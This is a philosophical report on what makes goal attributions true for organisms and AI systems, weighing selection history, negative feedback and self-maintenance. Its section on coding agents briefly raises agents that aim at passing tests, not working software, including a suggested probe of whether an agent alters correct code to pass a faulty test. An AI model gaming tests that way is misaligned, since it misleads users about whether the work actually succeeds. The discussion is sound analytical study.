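# Feedback, Teleonomy and Self-Maintenance as Alternatives to History in Attributing Goals to Organisms and AI Systems

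## Goals, functions and the appeal to history

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour tends, in an organised way, towards an end state or outcome that it can fail to reach. People apply the idea widely, saying that a wolf hunts to eat, a thermostat works to keep a room warm, and a chess program tries to win. The study of such ends is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Which systems count as goal-directed is open to argument. Tugby, in *Teleology*, somewhat tentatively includes house plants and thermostats, and thinks the water cycle might well count too.

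Philosophers also disagree about what makes such descriptions true. On a history-based, or "etiological", account, their truth depends on whether selection, learning or training kept some way of behaving because of an effect it had. On an ahistorical account, it depends only on the system's present organization, behaviour or surroundings. The decisive feature might be negative feedback, in which a gap between the actual state and a target state produces action that narrows the gap. It might instead be organizational closure, in which the parts of a living thing help to maintain the organization that maintains them.

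A neural network that plays chess seems to aim at winning. Its developers had it play millions of games against itself and adjusted it as it played, so that moves leading to wins became more likely. It now wins most of its games. But a marble released at the rim of a bowl also ends up at the bottom nearly every time, and hardly anybody thinks the marble aims at anything. Some fact must distinguish the network from the marble. It could be a fact about the past, since wins shaped the network and nothing comparable shaped the marble. It could be a fact about the present, since the network wins from thousands of different positions and recovers when an opponent's move sets it back. Or perhaps neither fact is enough, because the network, unlike a wolf, does nothing to keep itself in existence.

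### Functions, goals and purposes

Three claims about the chess network sound similar. The first is that a part of it has a function. A function is what a part or trait is for, as opposed to everything else it does. For example, the function of a certain group of units might be to detect threats to the king. The second claim is that the network as a whole has the goal of winning. The third is that its developers had a purpose in building it, perhaps to sell chess clubs a sparring partner that beginners would enjoy.

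The developers' purpose can be real even if the network does something else, such as beating every beginner in twenty moves. Garson points out in *Function and Teleology* that people ascribe functions to artifacts when they first appear, because the designer's intention is enough to confer one. A derived goal is one that a system has only because of its makers, its users or some larger system, whereas an intrinsic goal comes from the system itself. The fact that the developers wanted a winning network does not settle whether winning is an intrinsic goal of the network.

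Philosophers disagree about whether functions depend on goals or goals on functions. Tugby argues that functions depend on goals, so that a thermostat's metal strip has the function of gauging temperature because this contributes to the goal of the whole device. Much of the work that appeals to history began instead with organs, and asked what they are for without first settling whether the organism has goals. Behaviour connects the question of what organs are for with the question of whether organisms have goals. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) applies a single historical definition to hearts, instincts and learned behaviours, and offers it as a definition of purpose as well. If this definition is extended to a whole system, the system's goal is the effect for which selection or learning kept its way of behaving.

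### Wright's definition and the leaking hose

Explanations that cite a function seem to run backwards. Nerve fibres must already have their myelin sheaths before the myelin can speed up any signals, so how can the speeding-up explain why the myelin is there? The philosopher Larry Wright answered in 1973 with a two-part definition. The function of X is Z when:

- (a) X is there because it does Z; and
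- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood fits Wright's definition of a function, since hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. Hearts also thump, but the thumping does not explain why any animal has a heart. Windscreen wipers fit the definition too, since a manufacturer put them on the car because they clear water. Wright could cover both organs and artifacts because the definition does not specify what kind of process makes the "because" true.

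The philosopher Christopher Boorse challenged the account on that point in 1976 with an example that Garson retells. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical. Every scientist who comes to seal it passes out, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking out scientists is a consequence of its being there. Both clauses hold, yet the leak has no function. Boorse also gave a more ordinary example. Obesity can make a person sedentary, which keeps the person obese, but making people sedentary is not its function.

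Millikan had a different objection to Wright's use of "because". Wright denied that "because X does Z" amounts to "because things like X have done Z in the past". Millikan argued that a fact about what X does now would then have to explain why X is there, and that Wright never explained how it could.

### The repair: a history of selection

The standard repair to Wright's account specifies selection where Wright left the explanation open. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan's definition, roughly, gives two ways for an item to have F as a proper function. The item may be a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that did F, and exist because they did. Alternatively, it may come from a device that has F as its own function and normally gets F done by producing items of that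 sort. Both philosophers thus tie function to a selected effect, which is an effect that led to earlier instances of a trait being kept or copied, and so helps explain why the trait exists now.

The hose's leak no longer counts as having a function, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that gassed earlier scientists. Garson observes that it is also not there because it was better than some alternative at knocking people out.

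For Millikan, the main merit of appealing to history is that it allows something to have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans. Pointing to what typical members of the kind do will not explain this, because even a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. Such failures are a problem for theories that derive purposes from present dispositions. Wright had a separate formula for goals, on which an animal does something for the sake of an outcome when the behaviour tends to bring about the outcome and occurs because of that tendency. Millikan finds no non-arbitrary way to say how strong the tendency must be.

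Millikan also suspects that dispositional theories tacitly rely on history. A mouse is disposed to escape from cats, but not under water, at 1,000 degrees or without oxygen, so specifying the relevant conditions requires a notion of normal conditions for mice. These can't simply be average conditions, because throwing every other mouse into outer space would then change what the remaining mouse is disposed to do under "normal" conditions. She concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which mice's dispositions actually helped them survive in the past. Anyone who defines goals by what a system would do under disturbance, and wants to avoid appealing to history, needs another way to specify the relevant conditions.

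The historical view has an odd consequence for an exact double of a living person formed by accident from scattered molecules. On Millikan's definition, the double's heart is not for pumping, and when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. By the same reasoning, a network formed by chance with exactly the same parameters as the chess network would play the same moves but have no goal. Millikan accepts the verdict about the double and compares the double to fool's gold. In her view, present organization is excellent evidence of purpose but does not constitute it, just as turning litmus paper red is evidence of acidity but is not what makes something an acid. Readers who find this implausible have a reason to consider the ahistorical accounts.

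### Learning, training and frozen networks

Natural selection works on populations over generations, which makes it a poor fit for a single system that learns. Several philosophers have therefore widened the notion of selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, describe how Garson extended it to learning, antibody production and the pruning of the young brain. A developing brain grows far more connections between neurons than it keeps. Connections that tend to fire together survive, and the rest disappear. The survivors need not be copies of earlier connections. They outlasted their competitors because of something they did, and on Garson's generalized theory, such differential retention can create a function just as differential reproduction can.

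Learned habits can then have functions too. In 1905 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of effect", according to which reinforcement preserves some behaviours while others die out. A rat's habit of pressing a lever leaves no offspring, but because it brought food, it lasted while other habits faded. The philosopher Patrick Butlin's theory of learned goals applies a similar idea to AI systems.

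If functions don't require copying, the leak in the hose might again count as having one, because it has persisted. Requiring competition rules this out, since the leak had no competitors, unlike the synapses in a growing brain.

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, an automatic procedure scores the outputs and gradually adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers then fix the weights, producing a frozen policy, a trained network that doesn't change during use. They may place it inside an agent, a program that passes the network's outputs to tools such as a web browser and returns the results to the network as new input.

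Training may not be selection in the sense that the theory needs. It usually adjusts one network rather than selecting among many, so the competitors would have to be tendencies inside the network, which training strengthens or weakens. Human choice also plays a large part, because the developers decide what scores well. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot held around 1900 that design and natural selection are two forms of one process, in which one possibility wins out over another because of an apparent advantage. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, rejects this view on the grounds that "selection for an advantage" has different meanings when a person chooses between imagined options and when organisms actually live or die. Training has elements of both, since the developers choose a scoring rule with an outcome in mind and the procedure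 then keeps whatever actually scores well.

This report assumes, for comparison, that training counts as the relevant kind of history. The network's tendencies to play certain moves persisted because those moves led to wins, so on this assumption winning is a selected effect of its behaviour. Without the assumption, a history-based account would offer little help in attributing goals to AI systems, and its rivals would be preferred by default.

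A network may be trained in several stages, so a historical view must specify which stage determines its goals. Vestigial organs raise a similar question in biology. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a small cyst where its ancestors had eyes, and biologists regard the cyst as an organ with no function, not as a defective eye. Garson reports that perhaps the most widely accepted historical view therefore bases functions on selection in the recent past. If developers retrained the chess network to lose gracefully to beginners, then on such a view the network's goal would depend on the later training.

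### The complaint that historical functions are idle

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) discusses an old complaint against selected-effects accounts, "epiphenomenalism", which is that functions so defined make no difference to anything now going on. If the function of a heart depends only on what ancestral hearts did, then stating it gives no information about this heart or its contribution to this body. García-Valdecasas and Deacon make the point in physical terms. They argue that natural selection does no work because it only passively filters traits that organisms have already built and used, while the work of staying alive goes on in the present. Frozen networks sharpen the complaint. The chess network's weights and the position on the board fix how likely each move is, and they would do so even if the same weights had been drawn at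 random.

Defenders of selected-effects theories reply that a part's function cannot be just any useful thing it now does. The sound of a heartbeat may help save a patient's life by alerting a doctor to a problem, but making that sound is still not the heart's function. On this view, only history distinguishes a part's functions from its lucky benefits.

In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) conceded that selected functions lack the relevant causal efficacy, but held that they can still play a significant role when physiologists explain how a complex system operates. The concession weakens the historical view less than it might seem to, because that view never relied on ancestral pumping to move blood today. Ancestral pumping explains why hearts that pump exist, as training explains why weights that find checkmates exist. Predicting the network's next move, however,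 requires examining the network itself. The defenders' reply also succeeds only if no present feature can distinguish functions from lucky effects, and Mossio and colleagues deny this.

### Five tests for an account of goals

Tugby sets four requirements for a theory of function. It should identify what in the world makes function claims true, fit the way people use the word, make sense of explanations that cite functions, and distinguish malfunctioning from having no function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon set six, including an account of how the organism benefits and of the physical work that keeps it alive. These two requirements would favour self-maintenance from the outset, so they are poorly suited to a neutral comparison. The five requirements below do not presuppose an answer, and they apply to AI systems as well as organisms.

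1. An account must exclude systems that merely end up somewhere, like the marble in the bowl. Millikan would also exclude clouds, which produce rain in the water cycle but have no purpose. Since Tugby is willing to consider the water cycle, the boundary is not obvious.

2. It must allow failure. A chess network that loses may have been trying to win all along, and its case has to come out differently from that of a network with no such goal.

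3. It must settle which goal the system has. In training, winning a game and causing the scoring program to record a win always went together. History does not automatically choose between them, because whatever preserved a tendency that led to the one preserved a tendency that led to the other.

4. It must explain behaviour. Citing the goal should help someone understand why the system acts as it does, and preferably what it would do in circumstances it has not met before. This is where the complaint of idleness bites.

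5. It must be checkable. William Harvey announced in 1628 that the heart's function is to circulate the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published, and critics of selected effects ask how Harvey could have known. Millikan's answer is that she offers a theory of what functions are, as chemists did when they identified water with H₂O, and people could recognise water long before that. The answer protects the definition, but anyone who attributes a goal on historical grounds still needs evidence about the history. For organisms that evidence is patchy. For AI systems much of it exists in training records, though these usually sit with the developer, and an outsider may have nothing to examine except what the frozen policy does.

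## Goals as negative feedback

If having a goal is simply a way of responding to error, an observer could discover a system's goal from its behaviour alone. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed such a theory in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the actual state and an intended one. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

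### Classifying behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with a "behavioristic" method, which relates an object's output to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. The method ignores materials and internal structure, so it can put a cat and a machine in the same class. They contrast it with a "functional" method, which studies internal organization ("functional" here does not refer to what a part is for).

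They then divide behaviour by a series of distinctions:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that remains outside it.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random if not. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.
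- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. The three authors reserve the word "teleological" for this class.
- Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be.

Predictions also differ in order. The cat needs only first-order prediction because it predicts a single path, the mouse's. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order.

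"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses four machines to show that only some machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock's designer had a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun's owner may aim at something but can also fire at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is "intrinsically purposeful".

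The makers of the gun and the makers of the torpedo may both have wanted to sink ships, but only the torpedo steers by signals from its target. On the feedback account, this makes it purposeful regardless of its history. A torpedo that came together by accident from scrap metal would be just as purposeful as one from a factory, whereas on Millikan's historical definition the accidental one would have no purpose.

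### Why no cause in the future is needed

Scientists had come to distrust teleology largely because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. Feedback removes this requirement. Suppose a torpedo homes in on engine noise and the ship lies ten degrees to its left. The noise is stronger at the left-hand sensor, and this difference makes the mechanism turn the rudder left. As the torpedo turns toward the ship, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens. Each cause precedes its effect. The collision causes none of these movements, so their explanation is the same even if the torpedo runs out of fuel before it reaches the ship.

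Rosenblueth and colleagues make the stronger and more puzzling claim that purposefulness, as they define it, is independent of causality. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, considers three interpretations. The first is that they were contrasting circular causation with one-way causation, and the second is that they thought of purpose as a useful description that explains nothing. Nahas prefers the third, that causes belong to the study of an object's inner organization and purposes to the study of its behaviour, so the notion of a backward cause confuses the two. If purpose were only a description, the theory would fail the requirement that goals explain behaviour. But saying that a torpedo steers by its error is more informative than saying that it tends to hit ships, because it also indicates what the torpedo would do if the ship turned.

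### Two tensions in the 1943 paper

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, yet it calls a torpedo's purpose intrinsic. An intrinsic purpose would not depend on anyone's interpretation, and if interpretation were enough, a clock could be interpreted as aiming at noon. The paper concedes that its definition is vague and defends the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. It treats it as a physiological fact that a person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions. That may be true of people, but it does not explain what makes a torpedo's purpose intrinsic.

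Their narrower idea of control by error is a better criterion, because an observer can test for it by moving the target and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Nahas objects that a definition based on outward behaviour still cannot separate a machine's own purposes from those its makers or users give it. The objection is partly right. The contrast with the gun gives a reason to say that the steering belongs to the torpedo, but somebody else decided that it should steer towards ships, just as a householder sets a thermostat's temperature. Feedback can therefore be evidence that a machine is pursuing a target, but not that the target is an intrinsic goal.

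The paper is also inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but then describes purposeful behaviour that lacks it. A snake sees a frog before striking, but the strike is too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to correct it. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses, one for a signal from the goal that only starts an action and the other for a signal that guides the action continuously.

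This suggestion does not cover another of their examples, a machine set to hit a shining object although it cannot detect light. The machine receives no signal from the object, and it is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun. It would be more consistent to look for feedback over a longer stretch of behaviour. If a snake misses and then strikes again with a corrected aim, the series of strikes involves feedback even though no single strike does.

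### A feedback loop in numbers

A simple loop shows what correcting an error involves. Let *r* be the target, *x*ₙ the state after *n* steps, and *e*ₙ = *r* − *x*ₙ the error. At each step the system changes its state by a fraction *k* of the error:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *k e*ₙ

Subtracting both sides from *r* gives the next error:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) *e*ₙ

After *n* steps, the error is therefore (1 − *k*)ⁿ times its original value. Suppose a room is at 12 degrees and the target is 20, so the error starts at 8. An idealized thermostat that can both heat and cool would behave as follows.

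| *k* | Error at successive steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | No correction |
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The room approaches the target steadily |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | It overshoots, but by less each time |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | It swings back and forth for ever |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | The swings grow |
| −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | Positive feedback drives it away from the target |

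The error shrinks toward zero only if *k* is between 0 and 2. When *k* is 2.5, the thermostat adds 20 degrees to a room that is 8 degrees too cold, and the room reaches 32. It then removes 30 degrees, which cools the room to 2, and the next correction heats it to 47.

The loop can also withstand a steady disturbance. Suppose an open window cools the room by one degree at every step. With *k* = 0.5, the error settles at 2 degrees, because correcting half of that error exactly offsets the degree lost. Without feedback, the room would keep losing a degree at every step while the window stayed open.

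Rosenblueth and colleagues compare growing oscillation with a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. A patient with this damage may have no obvious trouble at rest, but when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Nahas recounts that Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness produced such an effect, and Rosenblueth immediately named "purpose tremor". Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. They explain the oscillation as the result of poorly damped feedback turning positive at certain frequencies. The loop above has no frequencies, but it shows how corrections in the right direction can make things worse by being too large.

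The oscillating system also shows how this theory allows for failure. With *k* = 2.5, the room gets further from 20 degrees at every step, yet the gap between its temperature and 20 determines each change. If someone resets the target to 15, the swings will centre on 15 instead. A temperature that merely wandered would not respond to the new setting. The theory can attribute a goal to a system that never reaches it, provided it defines goals by how error controls the system, not by whether the system reaches them.

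### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat works only if somebody has connected it the right way round. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) asks how a system could find the right connections for itself. His standard case is a kitten by a fire. At first the kitten may paw at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it. Later it sits at a distance that keeps its skin neither too hot nor too cold, and it moves when the fire burns higher or lower.

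Ashby calls an animal's variables essential if they are closely tied to its survival and linked to one another, so that a marked change in one sooner or later brings marked changes in the others. Shortening a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. For example, when blood sugar falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose. When blood sugar rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and the liver removes glucose from the blood.

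These reactions are inborn, whereas the kitten has to learn. Ashby explains learning by "ultrastability", which adds a second kind of change to ordinary feedback. Some of the system's settings stay fixed while its main variables remain within bounds. If a variable crosses a critical value, a setting jumps to a new value, which changes how the whole system behaves. If the new behaviour also takes a variable out of bounds, a setting jumps again. The jumps stop when the system reaches a combination of settings that keeps the variables within bounds.

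Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the principle. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top and sent the other three a current that depended on how far its magnet had turned from the centre. Rotary switches, one per unit, set the strength and direction of these currents' effects. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together had 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. If a magnet turned about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch began to step through its positions.

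In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The magnet moved outward, the switch moved one position, and the magnet returned. When he reversed the connection again, three switch positions failed before a fourth worked. In another trial he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but it became unstable when he removed the fibre.

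Ashby contrasts the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will respond to a small roll by increasing it, and will never correct the error. A homeostat would also increase the roll, but only until the roll became large enough to move its switches and change its wiring. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ultrastability as a fast loop that keeps a system within its bounds and a slow loop that revises the bounds. In the homeostat, however, the bounds stayed at 45 degrees while the wiring changed.

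The homeostat can also have a goal on a history-based account. Ashby writes of a "natural selection" of behaviour patterns, and after a few trials the switches are in their current positions because those positions kept the magnets steady when others did not. The two accounts differ when a new homeostat's first random setting happens to be stable. The machine has not yet rejected any setting, so it has no trial-and-error history that could give it a goal. On the feedback account it already has a goal, because its magnets resist displacement and its relays are ready to act.

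Ashby's bounds are also relevant to Millikan's complaint that theories based on present dispositions rely on an unexplained notion of normal conditions. Ashby insists that nobody can call a system stable without first stating the region in which it is supposed to stay. An experimenter can find that region for an animal without knowing its ancestry, by disturbing a variable and seeing whether it recovers or the animal dies. The homeostat, however, does not die when a magnet passes 45 degrees. Ashby chose that limit, so the machine's goal is derived. Theories that base goals on self-maintenance emphasize this difference between animals and the homeostat.

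### A coding agent as a feedback system

When a chess network receives a position and returns a move, the calculation runs only from input to output. Nothing measures the result and corrects the calculation while it is under way, so a single pass through a network is like the snake's strike. Language models are slightly different, since they produce text piece by piece and take each piece back in as input. Engineers would call this feedback in the broad sense that also includes an amplifier returning part of its output to its input, but negative feedback also requires an error relative to a target.

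A coding agent can meet that requirement, because its tools let it edit files and run programs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps the company's agent might take when asked to fix failing tests (small programs that check whether code gives the expected results). The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. The parts of this loop correspond to the parts of older machines.

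| | Thermostat | Homing torpedo | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The set temperature | Contact with the ship | All tests pass |
| Error signal | The gap between set and measured temperature | The ship's direction relative to the torpedo's heading | The failing tests and their messages |
| Correction | Heating more or less | Turning the rudder | Editing the code |

A thermostat's error has a size and a direction, while a failed test may show only that something is wrong. An agent that made random edits until the tests passed would resemble the homeostat stepping through its switch positions. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) reports evidence that the content of the signal can guide the correction. On one repair task, a language model given generic feedback changed the code substantially, but its pass rate stayed at 0.143. Feedback about the specific error raised the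 rate to 0.469. On another task, error reports alone gave unreliable results, but a diagnosis of the underlying cause led to a successful repair in all five runs.

Without an outside signal, repeated correction can do harm. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small language models repeatedly look for bugs in contest programs, with no tests to run and no record of earlier edits. In one setting that began with correct programs, a model broke the code at 29 per cent of the steps that started with working code, and repaired it at only 6 per cent of those that started with broken code. Many runs ended in cycles in which the model kept adding and removing the same changes. Some cycles alternated between a working version and a broken one, much like the loop with *k* = 2. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside one model that tracked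 its judgement that code contained bugs, and suppressing this pattern made the model stop editing. The process therefore had an error signal of a kind, but its target was code in which the model found no bugs, whether or not the code worked.

An agent can also have a target and receive an error signal but, for part of a run, make no correction. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran one set of tests 22 times, and another test 18 times, and used up its allowance of steps without changing the code again.

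### How much the loop explains

Agents run tests often, but they may depend on them less than this suggests. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 records of agents repairing software and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. They then gave three agents the same 200 repair tasks, with and without permission to run tests. Banning tests lowered the success rate of the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Codex obeyed the ban almost perfectly, and on one set of 100 tasks it solved 74 without tests and 73 with them. The commercial agents completed 54 to 66 per cent of cases in a single edit, depending on the agent and the condition.

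The feedback loop can be present even when the first edit is correct. A thermostat still regulates a room that is already warm, because it would respond if the room cooled, and an agent whose tests pass at once might likewise have edited the code again if they had failed. The cases in which tests were banned are harder for the feedback account to explain. The agents could still search and read the code, so they had some feedback from their surroundings, but they no longer had test results showing whether a repair worked. If having the goal of repairing the bug requires that kind of feedback, then Codex lost the goal and still solved just as many tasks. It seems more plausible that feedback is one way of pursuing a goal and that a well-aimed single attempt is another. In that case, something besides feedback has to explain what makes the attempt well aimed.

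Feedback helps to settle which goal an agent has. History alone could not distinguish the goal of winning at chess from that of causing the scoring program to record a win. In coding, a user wants working software, while the agent's feedback loop checks only whether the code passes its tests. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without access to tests. Where the agent had checked its own edits, its tests had passed at least once in 81 per cent of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex, but the official tests still rejected the repair. An observer could investigate whether an agent aims at working software or passing tests by giving it a faulty test and seeing whether it changes correct code to pass.

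The answer may vary with the design of the agent. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent may revise its repair of a bug up to five times in response to a fixed set of tests. A controlling program, whose only standard is the tests, submits the repair as soon as they pass, without consulting the agent again. A separate evaluator then decides whether the repair is correct. But the agent may also submit a repair that fails the tests, if they look incomplete, too specific or wrong. It is then applying another standard, presumably one that it takes from the description of the bug.

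### Whose loop is it?

The language model proposes the edits, but other programs run the tests, return the messages and change the files. Engineers' terminology doesn't settle which of these has the goal. Wang and colleagues treat the language model as the regulator, the part that controls. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which applies control theory to models that correct their own answers, treats the model as the "plant", the part being controlled, and assigns control to a separate component that writes correction prompts.

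Ashby held that stability belongs to a whole system, not to any of its parts. A thermostat's heat-sensitive capsule, for example, does not keep a room warm by itself. He also thought the line between an organism and its environment was partly arbitrary when studying how they work together. A sculptor's chisel may count as part of what shapes the marble, or as part of what the sculptor's nervous system has to control. On this view, the coding loop includes the model, its tools and the code. It can also include the user, since Anthropic describes the user as part of the loop, able to interrupt and redirect the agent.

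The smallest system that contains the target, the error signal and the correction is the network together with its tools and a text record of the request, the earlier edits and the latest failures. The surrounding program supplies this record each time because a frozen network retains nothing from one pass to the next. People attribute the goal of staying upright to a cyclist, not to the cyclist and bicycle together, even though the feedback passes through the handlebars. By analogy, the goal of passing the tests might belong to the network alone. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a cyclist carries the effects of the last wobble in their own body, while the network depends on the external record.

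The network also has nothing like the homeostat's switches during a run, because its weights are fixed. The same weights may serve thousands of runs at once, and the runs' targets can be incompatible. One user's tests may require dates to begin with the day, and another's with the year. On the feedback account, each run has its own goal, and the network contributes a general ability to turn error messages into corrections.

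## Which systems that reach an end state are goal-directed?

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, much as a thermostat brings a chilled room back to 20 degrees. A definition of goals that covers the thermostat may cover the marble too, while a stricter one may leave out some animals. Critics of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) raised both problems. Later philosophers tried to solve them by adding conditions to the definition, and AI researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness directly.

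### Taylor's exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's basic definitions too broad. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a motionless rock counts as behaving whenever a stream flows past it. Their definition of a goal relied on a "definite correlation" with another object or event, but they never explained "correlation". Taylor observed that the word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and almost anything that comes to rest meets that condition.

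Nahas recounts two of Taylor's examples, both about machines that the 1943 paper had classed as having no goal. In one, someone adds a weight to the roulette wheel so that it tends to stop at the same number. In the other, the clock breaks down at midnight on 1 January. Each machine now ends in a definite final condition, so the definition would make it intrinsically purposive.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They did not try to exclude the wheel. According to Tugby, they seem happy to call fairly simple processes goal-directed, and their examples include a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass. The broken clock is easier to exclude because it does not recover from disturbance. A compass needle turned away from north swings back, but the hands of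 a stopped clock stay wherever someone moves them.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also refused to use designers' intentions to decide whether a machine is goal-directed. If a weapon reliably pursued targets that its designers never meant it to attack, its behaviour would still be directed at those targets. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes another of their illustrations, a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver.

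It would probably make little difference to the analysis of the steering, but their description of the car already includes its purpose. Someone watching from the roadside would see only a car staying behind a man, and a bodyguard's car might do the same for several miles. Nahas reports that they required that an observer be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, so they needed to explain how an observer could tell which purpose the act has.

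### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed this problem, and a related one, in 1959 and 1963. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that a system can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct its behaviour at some time. According to Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, Scheffler reasoned that the final state, such as the torpedo's contact with the ship, cannot send these signals because it still lies in the future while the torpedo is steering. The sender must be an object that already exists, such as the ship. Some of Rosenblueth and Wiener's examples fit this reading, including a mechanical dog whose goal is the rabbit it chases.

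But a cat may crouch at a mousehole after the last mouse has gone, waiting for a mouse when none is there to send signals. Nahas finds this difficulty, which predates cybernetics, in a 1918 article by the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry. Perry pointed out that a person can hunt for a pin without hunting for any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is no pin to find. He compared the missing pin to a key that would fit a certain lock if the key existed.

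Treating the goal as an object is a problem even when the object is present. Rosenblueth and Wiener mention that a light-sensitive machine may seek light or avoid it. The machine receives the same signals from the light in both cases, so the light alone cannot distinguish the two goals. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal has to be a relation between the machine and the object, and that the machine's internal structure determines how it responds to the signals.

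Scheffler's other difficulty is that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals. The cat may be after a mouse, a meal of any kind, or the cream its owner gives it for hunting. In Tugby's example, a baby cries at night but his parents sleep through it, so the outcome doesn't show whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If the behaviour doesn't favour one goal over the others, a theory that defines goals by outward behaviour has nothing else that could make one of them the real goal.

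One response is that the system contains a representation of its goal. The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a feedback system works from this representation rather than from signals that the target sends. The position of a thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees even if the room never gets that warm, and the cat could have an internal representation of a mouse. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. The ability to represent what does not exist also looks like a mark of minds, and the feedback theory was supposed to explain goals without assuming minds. A defender could reply that the dial doesn't need to represent anything and only has to set the temperature at which correction stops. That reply works for thermostats, but nobody has found an equivalent of the dial in a cat.

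The alternative is to look at what the system would do. Scheffler described a dog trapped in a cave that paws at the door. Even if the door never opens, it may be true that the dog would leave if it opened. In the same way, the cat would pounce if a mouse appeared. Such conditionals can also help distinguish between goals, because a cat that only wanted cream would stop waiting if its owner put down a saucer of it.

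Lowell Nissen objected in 1997 that the conditionals may not match the goal. In Tugby's version of the objection, the dog's goal really is to leave the cave, but when the door opens it feels the frost outside and decides to stay in. Adding "provided the dog's goal does not change" would make the definition circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" would too, though less obviously, because the ideal conditions are the ones that leave the goal unaltered. Tugby also asks what makes such conditionals true. If the answer is the dog's goal, the theory is circular again, because it uses those conditionals to explain the goal.

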